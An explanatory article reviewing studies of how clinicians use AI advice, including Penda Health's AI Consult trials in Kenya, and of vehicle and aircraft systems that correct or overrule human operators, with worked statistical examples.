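In a second randomized trial, people acted on the score more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors with access to a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

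The amount of information the AI shared with its users may explain why these workers gained and the radiologists didn't. The radiologists' AI used the same image they were reading to answer the same question. The Colorado score summarized old records, while the team also had a new allegation that the score didn't include. Workers could look up most of those records themselves, but they knew what the score left out, which gave them a clear reason to depart from it.

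### Physicians who hear the AI first or second

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they could use it however they liked. Everett, Bunning and colleagues later tested whether a more structured procedure would help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they compared two orders for the AI's advice and the physician's own judgment, using 70 physicians and the same written cases.

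Researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticize both. In one group the physician saw the AI's analysis before giving her own. In the other she answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and kept or revised her answers. In both groups she received the advice before her answer was final, unlike a physician who is warned about an order she has already given.

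| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Score before seeing the AI | – | 75% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The AI alone averaged 87%. Neither the three-point gap between the groups nor the difference in time was statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference. The trial does not support the idea that physicians should always commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

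Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at the case again, since it compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's analysis. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in the part of their experiment where radiologists read every case first without the AI and then with it. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of the physician-first cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis, but fell in 8%.

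Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the structured procedure. But the physicians also had more experience with AI: 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Only a trial that randomly assigned physicians to the structured or the ordinary procedure could separate the effect of the procedure from that of the physicians' experience.

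The order affected the AI too. In the physician-first group, physicians pasted in their own answers with the case, and the model was instructed to disregard them in its own analysis. It didn't do so reliably. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, but only 3% when it had not. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. A hospital could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

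### Stated confidence and explanations

A stated confidence should help people tell good advice from bad if it is calibrated and they know how to use it. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, but the uncertain ones still misled them. In Colorado the screen showed both the score and the chance of removal, yet the teams appear to have discussed only the score. A score of 20 out of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, not the near-certainty it suggests, and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance.

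Explanations reduce over-reliance on AI advice in some conditions but not in others. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made an answer much easier to check than to work out alone.

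A person can check an AI's explanation against the record when it cites a specific finding. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI cited a patient's fever, and a physician replied that the case mentioned no fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the AI withdrew the claim. If the AI had instead said that the overall pattern resembled an infection, the physician would have had nothing to look up.

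### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing the procedure to make people think about a case before they can rely on the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people who were choosing ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. One version made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

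These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they might be least useful for hospital staff who most readily accept an answer.

Later trials with physicians suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice can add little time and need not make the tool less enjoyable to use. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added 57 seconds to cases that took more than ten minutes, or 92 seconds once they excluded physicians who hadn't followed the procedure. In the physician-first group, 98% enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of the AI-first group. But these were volunteers in a paid one-hour session who probably liked AI to begin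 with, and physicians with patients waiting may resent the extra minute more.

Liu and Wu's reminders are another form of forcing. They interrupted the physician only when she and the AI disagreed, which takes less time than interrupting every case but does nothing about the errors that both make. The reminders may also lose their effect as people get used to them.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that this research concentrates on the professional who uses the AI, while the person affected by the decision may still have no way to question it. For example, a more thoughtful caseworker gives a family some protection, but that doesn't give the family a say in the decision.

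### Evidence instead of an answer

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he called *evaluative AI*. He argued that a recommendation, even with an explanation, takes control of the decision away from the person, who can only accept or reject what the AI recommends. In his design, the physician names the diagnoses she is considering, and the software gives evidence for and against each one. It can help her narrow down the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one.

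An AI adviser can calculate the *weight of evidence* for each finding, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Suppose fever is three times as likely if the patient's knee is infected as if it isn't, and crystals in the knee fluid are a third as likely. Fever then counts for infection as much as crystals count against it, so together they leave the probability of infection unchanged. The physician can see both findings, and she might also know that the patient has had gout for years and that the fever is new.

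Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI*. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation, which is an expected drawback because people who never see the AI's answer can't adopt it when it is right.

Evaluative AI also leaves the person to combine the evidence, the step at which the radiologists went wrong. Fever and a raised white-cell count may both come from the same inflammation, and a physician who treats them as separate evidence of infection counts that inflammation twice. The software could warn her about related findings or combine them into one. It also has to suggest diagnoses she hasn't thought of, because the correct one may not be among those she is considering.

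The tool that Everett and colleagues built used part of Miller's idea. Its summary listed evidence for and against both the physician's diagnoses and the AI's. The tool also gave the AI's ranked list of diagnoses, so the trial didn't test how physicians would do with the evidence alone.

### If the AI is usually right

All these methods make people slower to accept the AI's answer, which could make decisions worse if the AI is more accurate than the people using it.

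A hypothetical example illustrates when the objection holds. Suppose the physician's first answer differs from the AI's in 100 yes-or-no cases. With a plain recommendation, she follows wrong advice 50% of the time and rejects right advice 20% of the time. With a forcing design, she follows wrong advice only 30% of the time but rejects right advice 35% of the time.

| AI is right in | Errors with plain recommendation | Errors with forcing |
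|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 disagreements | 29 | 33.5 |
| 40 of 100 disagreements | 38 | 32 |

Forcing helps only if the AI is right in fewer than about 57% of disagreements. With a strong AI, it does harm even though it reduces over-reliance as intended. A researcher who reported only over-reliance would call it a success in both rows. The results from physicians point the same way. The AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, and physicians who saw its answer first did no worse than those who first committed to their own.

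The objection is therefore sound wherever the AI is usually right when it and the physician disagree. But those cases can't be identified from the AI's overall accuracy. The radiologists' AI outperformed most of them, yet they performed worse when they saw its uncertain predictions. A hospital could show high-confidence answers at once and ask for the physician's own view first when the AI's confidence is low or it lacks information the physician has. In some uncertain cases, showing no prediction might be better.

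Taken to its logical conclusion, the objection would justify letting the AI decide alone. If the physician is kept in the decision because, for example, she knows the patient, that is also a reason to give her a chance to use that knowledge.

To apply the 57% test, the hospital needs to know how often the AI is right when physicians disagree with it, and that can change as the AI or the physicians improve. If physicians always see the AI's answer first, the hospital has no record of what they would have said without it. The hospital could collect this record in a random tenth of cases by asking physicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

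## AI checks made after a person decides

A hospital also gets a record of its physicians' own judgement if the AI checks each decision only after they have written it down. PRAIM's safety net checked mammograms this way after a radiologist had judged them harmless. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses software called AI Consult to check whole consultations this way. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a physician.

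### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The clinical officer examines the patient and fills in an electronic record with separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time she leaves a field, the software sends what she has written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems for each alert level. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

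Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues. Even a red alert is only advisory, because she can then either change her entry, which the model will check again, or leave it as it is.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinical officer who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The copilot, AI Consult, flagged that the diagnosis didn't account for this anaemia, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record.

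Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient, and changing them was awkward. Checking each field as the officer fills it in avoids this, but only if officers type during the consultation, so Penda had to coach those used to writing their notes afterwards.

An earlier version ran only when an officer asked for it, which happened in about 60% of visits. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before Penda replaced that version. The model had given actively harmful advice in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk in the officer's first draft. That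 is fewer than two risks removed for each harmful recommendation that reached the final notes, though the counts don't show how serious the risks or the recommendations were.

Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 of the model's responses and found none harmful. At the rate the physicians found, the staff should have seen about eight harmful responses. Either the cases were different or the staff applied a more lenient standard.

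### How often an alert is right

The share of alerts that are right is called *precision*, and it depends on the person as well as the software. The checking AI in the earlier worked example flagged 80% of errors (*s*) and raised false alerts on 5% of correct decisions (*q*). If the person is wrong in a share *h* of cases, then

precision = hs / (hs + (1 − h)q)

The table applies this to 1,000 decisions by a physician who is wrong 15% of the time and 1,000 by one who is wrong 2% of the time.

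| | Wrong 15% of the time | Wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 150 | 20 |
| True alerts | 120 | 16 |
| False alerts | 42.5 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 74% | 25% |

The software is equally good in both columns. The more accurate physician gets three false alerts for every true one because she makes so few errors for the software to find. For the alerts she gets to be right 74% of the time, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

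She may get no benefit from the alerts. If she follows 60% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, as in the earlier example, her error rate rises from 2% to 2.02%, and she also spends time reading the alerts.

Running more checks on each visit makes a false alert more likely. If an AI checks five fields in every visit, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alert, about 23% of visits with no mistakes will produce at least one.

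### Alert fatigue

People who receive many unhelpful alerts tend to stop paying attention to any of them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. This is partly reasonable, since a physician whose alerts are wrong three times out of four has good reason to only glance at each one. But she will then miss some of the correct ones.

When Penda's developers set the alert threshold too low during testing, they immediately saw that it produced too many alerts. Some red alerts concerned details missing from the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required officers to change drastically how they recorded histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Even correct alerts can therefore contribute to fatigue. Other alerts concerned missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

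A programming fault made matters worse. When an officer acknowledged a red alert about one field, the software checked the next field while she was still filling it in, which could produce another red alert. Penda changed the trigger to prevent this. It also reserved red alerts for the most serious gaps, such as missing vital signs, and used the yellow bell for lesser ones.

Korom and colleagues cite earlier research which found that clinicians followed advice more often when clinical decision support systems showed it automatically and avoided alert fatigue. Penda's redesign followed both principles, yet some officers still complained of fatigue. At the start of the roll-out, the model gave at least one red alert on its first check of a field in about 45% of visits.

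Korom and colleagues compared the model's final color for each visit with physicians' ratings of the quality of care. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

| Part of the visit | Final signal red | Final signal yellow | Final signal green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
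| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The color made no detectable difference for tests but was informative for the other parts. Even so, the physicians found no meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis. These figures leave out alerts that officers had already resolved, so they don't measure the precision of all red alerts.

The green column is more worrying because a third of visits with a green signal for treatment still had a treatment error. An officer who took the green tick to mean that the treatment was correct would often be wrong. Penda added the tick because officers were pausing to see whether an alert would appear. It saves them time but may also encourage automation bias.

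### The 2025 roll-out

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background and recorded its alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of all four kinds:

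| Kind of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Several authors worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, which also made the model, funded the study, chose the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blind rating limit how far these interests could have affected the result, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

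The ratings also have weaknesses unrelated to their funding. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. They judged the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. By the end, their median note was about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. Language models rating the visits found a larger reduction in treatment errors (19% to 22%), but Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have been adapting their notes to suit a language model.

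AI Consult had little effect at first. During February, clinicians who saw the alerts left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as those whose alerts were hidden. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not appear reliably in those weeks.

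Penda then began to promote the software by appointing champions at each clinic, coaching clinicians individually and praising those who used the alerts well. It also told clinicians how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That share fell to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable.

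Under these measures, clinicians could still leave a red alert unresolved, but their managers would count it against them. Such pressure encourages people to follow true alerts, and may also encourage them to follow false ones.

Clinicians also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of visits in which at least one field was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the group that never saw the alerts. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what to put in the notes to avoid a red alert. Red alerts about treatment showed the same decline, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, although a fuller note can also make a prescription look better justified.

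If clinicians really were making fewer mistakes, the remaining alerts would be less precise, because the more accurate physician gets mostly false alerts. Penda would then have to keep reducing the false-alert rate for the alerts to stay as trustworthy as they were at the start.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

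### The randomized trial

A larger effort to measure patients' outcomes began four days after the roll-out ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial at all 16 Penda clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*). The trial was *cluster-randomized*, meaning the researchers randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and each patient's group depended on which officer they saw. It included 103 officers and 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 were in the main analysis.

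The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing more advanced care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in followed up by telephone on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians reviewed each possible failure.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
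|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and a ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the software reduced failures. It also did not rule out a worthwhile benefit, because the researchers' estimate of the difference ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more failure per 1,000.

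The independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to AI Consult. But with so few of these events, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

### Why the crude and adjusted figures disagree

More patients had treatment failures with AI Consult than without it, and the unadjusted odds ratio was about 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the ratio was 0.77, which means lower odds of failure with AI Consult. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

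An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic. The combined figures make it look harmful because most of its patients attended Clinic A, where failures were more common with or without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

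Something similar probably happened in Kenya, but Agweyu and colleagues don't give the number of failures at each clinic, so readers can't confirm it. A few officers with many patients and unusually high or low failure rates could also have contributed. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this agreement is less impressive than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

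The adjusted figure is the better guide to the software's effect because it compares patients in similar circumstances, but it is too uncertain to support a claim of benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", while noting that it wasn't statistically significant. The 23% is a reduction in adjusted odds, but readers could easily take it to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures.

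Missing patients add some uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These are small shares of the total, but the difference of 32 is not trivial compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians on the trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, were neutral about 40, and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These ratings suggest that bad advice was not the main obstacle, though they don't quite measure precision, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the officer's original plan was acceptable.

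Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%). The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Even if it objected to every response that followed the advice fully or not at all, at least 289 of its objections must concern partial responses. The true number is probably much higher, since the panel is unlikely to have objected often to officers who fully followed good advice.

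Many officers therefore read the alert and acted on it, but didn't do enough. The trial can't show why. An officer might have lacked time for the remaining steps, known that the patient couldn't afford another test, or made just enough changes to turn the signal yellow. Each of these problems would need a different remedy, and making alerts harder to dismiss wouldn't solve any of them.

Officers may also have known things the panel didn't, since the panel had not met the patients. In Michigan Public's report, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri said she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong. She also described a yellow alert about a baby's raised heart rate, which prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard signs of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She thought she would have sent him home without the alert.

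### Better notes without better outcomes

However, physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations from the trial gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each. These ratings are *process measures*, which describe what clinicians did or wrote, rather than *outcome measures* such as treatment failure, which describe what happened to patients.

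The trial found no gain in outcomes partly because treatment failures were rare and it had too few patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. In the 2025 study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by about 13%. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors AI Consult prevented were as dangerous as the rest, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering, detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author on the trial, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000.

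Even this calculation favors the software. The 2025 figures imply that clinicians without AI Consult made a treatment error in more than half of visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Most documented errors evidently caused no harm detectable within two weeks. Many minor illnesses get better whatever the clinician prescribes, and the harm from untreated high blood pressure may take years to appear. Outcomes also depend on what happens after the visit, such as whether the patient takes the medicine.

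The trial may also have underestimated what the software can do. The researchers added no incentives for officers to follow the alerts, whereas Penda had promoted the alerts heavily during the roll-out. Because the trial began soon afterwards, some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

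Care may have improved less than the notes did. The researchers found little sign of improvement in specific decisions. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic treatment was correct for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the model's cost of 4 cents, but the researchers chose this comparison after the trial.

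*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The ratings cover only the 491 later patients because of an early fault in the blinding.

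The health workers said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more tests that the physicians thought useless. Health workers added 27 tests for anaemia after reading the model's comments, and only one was positive.

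Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using the written records. They found errors in fewer of the revised plans, a drop of 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined those same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been chance. The academic physicians may have been better judges of long-term risk, particularly for patients with high blood pressure, but the physicians who had examined the patients knew things that were not in the notes.

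In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, as counted by another language model. The workers barely distinguished good advice from bad, so having a person make the final decision gave patients little protection from the advising model's mistakes.

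These health workers had less training than Kenya's clinical officers, and they knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. The physician's plan was also not always right. The study therefore can't show that AI Consult improved only the notes. But every rating of care in the two Kenyan studies came from written records, and in Nigeria that kind of evidence produced the more favorable result. Penda could have a physician examine a random sample of patients after the clinical officer does, which would require far fewer people than a trial of 130,000.

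## AI that can block or overrule a person

Clinical officers at Penda Health could leave a red alert unresolved and still give the patient the treatment they had chosen. An AI supervisor removes that option, so people can no longer limit the harm of a false alert by ignoring it. Makers of cars and aircraft have long built such systems because a driver or pilot in trouble may have no time to read advice.

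### Who guards whom

Toyota's Chauffeur and Guardian use the same sensors and software. Chauffeur drives the car, whereas Guardian watches for an approaching crash while a person drives, and can warn the driver, nudge the car or briefly take over. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Demonstrates Progress in Advanced Technology Research* describes an early test of Guardian with drowsy or distracted drivers. If a driver didn't react to a bend, the car warned her, then braked and steered to follow the road.

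Gill Pratt, then head of the institute, explained his reasons for Guardian in an interview with Ackerman, *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. When a self-driving car needs help only occasionally, the driver it depends on stops expecting to give it. If the car needs her once every 200,000 miles and she replaces it every 100,000, she would face an emergency about once in every two cars, after years in which nothing happened. Pratt's worry about over-trust is a version of Bainbridge's irony of automation.

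Pratt wanted to swap the jobs, so that the person drives and the car guards against mistakes. Machines are good at staying vigilant, while people are good at predicting what other people are about to do. The car would be a "blunder prevention device", inactive most of the time, and would only have to handle the worst cases.

Guardian is harder to build than this last step suggests. The software handles only the worst cases, but to recognize them it must assess every moment of every journey. In IEEE Spectrum's *Gill Pratt of Toyota*, Pratt described Guardian's technology as equivalent to that of a car that drives itself within set limits. According to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy*, Guardian can leave matters to the driver when it isn't able to help. This is its main advantage over a car whose passengers are all asleep.

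Pratt also argued that Guardian could save lives before Chauffeur was ready. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying passengers in several American cities, which weakens that argument there. The taxis don't affect his argument about over-trust, which concerns cars that still sometimes need a driver.

However, Guardian could itself produce over-trust. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt described a slalom course on which drivers with Guardian never hit a cone, whatever they did with the controls, yet felt fully in control. Drivers who can't feel the corrections may overestimate their own skill.

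### The smallest correction

Engineers call the principle behind such systems *minimal intervention*. The software changes the driver's command as little as safety allows. If *u* is the command the car carries out and *r* is the one the driver gave, the software chooses *u* to

minimize (u − r)², provided the car can still avoid a crash afterwards

If her command is safe, the smallest possible difference is zero and the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the car carries out the nearest safe command. Squaring matters when there are several controls, such as steering and brakes, because it favors small changes to each over a large change to one. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys this method, and *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the same kind of safety limit to cruise control and lane keeping.

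Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stationary truck, and its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

The driver hasn't noticed the truck and keeps her speed. At 40 metres from the truck, the software allows her command because the car could still stop with 6.7 metres to spare. At 33.3 metres, only full braking will prevent a crash, so the software overrides her command and brakes fully.

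Such a sudden switch is the opposite of a nudge. The method that Ames and colleagues describe avoids it by limiting how fast the spare distance can shrink. The less there is, the more slowly the car may use it up. If the driver keeps her speed, her spare distance shrinks by 20 metres every second. Braking at half strength halves that rate, and braking at full strength stops it shrinking. Suppose the rule lets the spare distance shrink each second by at most three times its current size. For a car still doing 20 m/s, the rule gives these limits:

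| Distance to truck | Spare distance | Fastest permitted shrinking | Least braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 11.7 m | 35 m/s | None |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | 20 m/s | None |
| 36.7 m | 3.3 m | 10 m/s | 3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 6 m/s² |

At 36.7 metres, the car brakes at 3 m/s² if the driver is doing nothing, but does not intervene if she is already braking at 4 m/s².

These figures are for perfect sensors and instant brakes. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car covers another 6 metres. If the sensor may also overstate the distance by 2 metres, the software has to start braking 41.3 metres from the truck instead of 33.3. The car now overrules the driver when she is 40 metres away, though she may have had room to stop or been about to steer around the truck. With a larger margin, the car prevents more crashes but also overrules more drivers who would have been fine.

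A margin that is too small can be useless. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the software waits until the truck is 33.3 metres away before braking, the car will hit it at about 11.5 m/s. Ames and colleagues note that their method steers a system back to safety if noise or modelling errors push it over the limit, but their simplest formula sets no bound on how strong a command can be. A car that has passed its last stopping point would have to brake harder than its tyres allow.

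Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, deal with this by calculating in advance every position and speed from which some available command will keep the machine safe, despite any errors within a stated bound. The controller never lets the machine leave that set. They tested it on a robot arm that a person steered through narrow passages. The arm had 6.5 mm of clearance on each side, but allowing for errors of up to 3 mm left only about 3.5 mm. The guarantee doesn't hold if an error exceeds the bound, and the method assumes that engineers know how the machine responds to commands.

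In a larger experiment, 66 people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot past obstacles, both with and without the controller. With the controller, nobody crashed, and people finished faster and felt more in control, even though it changed some of their commands. One participant said that they drove slowly and stayed ready to stop without the controller, but took shorter, more aggressive routes with it.

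This boldness had no downside in the simulation because the controller always had the obstacles' correct positions. Drivers who responded the same way on a road would lose some of the system's safety benefit and would be going faster when it failed.

### Emergency braking

Most evidence on overruling drivers comes from automatic emergency braking, a much simpler system than Guardian that applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted enough. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* describes an analysis that matched carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports. Cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes, according to Automotive Dive. The reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. Systems designed to brake for pedestrians and cyclists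 reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9%. In a later analysis, MITRE found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

Insurance data show a smaller benefit. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that emergency braking alone reduced the rate of property damage claims by 13%. This is compatible with the larger benefit, since many claims come from accidents that braking for the car in front couldn't prevent.

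None of these studies assigned cars to drivers at random, and people who buy better-equipped cars may drive differently. Emergency braking usually comes with a collision warning, and some drivers will have braked because of the warning. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of advice and overruling.

Automatic braking systems still miss hazards. In braking tests reported by Motor1, even cars rated "acceptable" failed to avoid a dummy motorcycle at 43 mph, and some hit it at more than 25 mph. A driver who wasn't relying on the system is no worse off when it misses a hazard than she would be in a car without it.

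Unneeded braking is harder to study because it appears in crash records only when there is a crash. It could easily be common, since emergencies are so rare. Suppose that once every 200,000 miles, a driver averaging 30 mph faces a crash that only the car can prevent. Software that decides ten times a second whether to brake will make 240 million decisions over that distance. If it wrongly brakes in one decision out of ten million, it will brake unnecessarily about 24 times for each crash it prevents.

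Drivers might accept even that, because braking unnecessarily usually causes only a jolt, while a crash can kill. Waiting until the last moment also helps, since most attentive drivers will have braked or steered away by then. But a car that waits sometimes brakes too late to stop and can only reduce the speed of the impact.

### Aircraft that correct their pilots

Pratt took the idea for Guardian partly from fighter jets. When the pilot moves the stick, a computer interprets the movement and adjusts the control surfaces, keeping the plane stable and within its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds and angles at which it can fly safely.

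Airliners differ in whether the computer or the pilot has final authority at the plane's flight limits. In normal operation, Airbus's computer-controlled planes refuse commands that would stall the plane or bank it beyond 67 degrees. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near its limits, but a pilot who pulls or pushes hard enough can exceed them. A pilot may have good reason to exceed a limit, such as avoiding another aircraft, but may also do it in a panic.

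A safe envelope is easier to define for an aircraft than for a car. Ryan Eustice, who led automated driving at Toyota's institute, explains in Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* that an aircraft's envelope depends largely on its own motion. A car's envelope also depends on where the road goes and what other drivers and pedestrians will do next, which the software has to predict.

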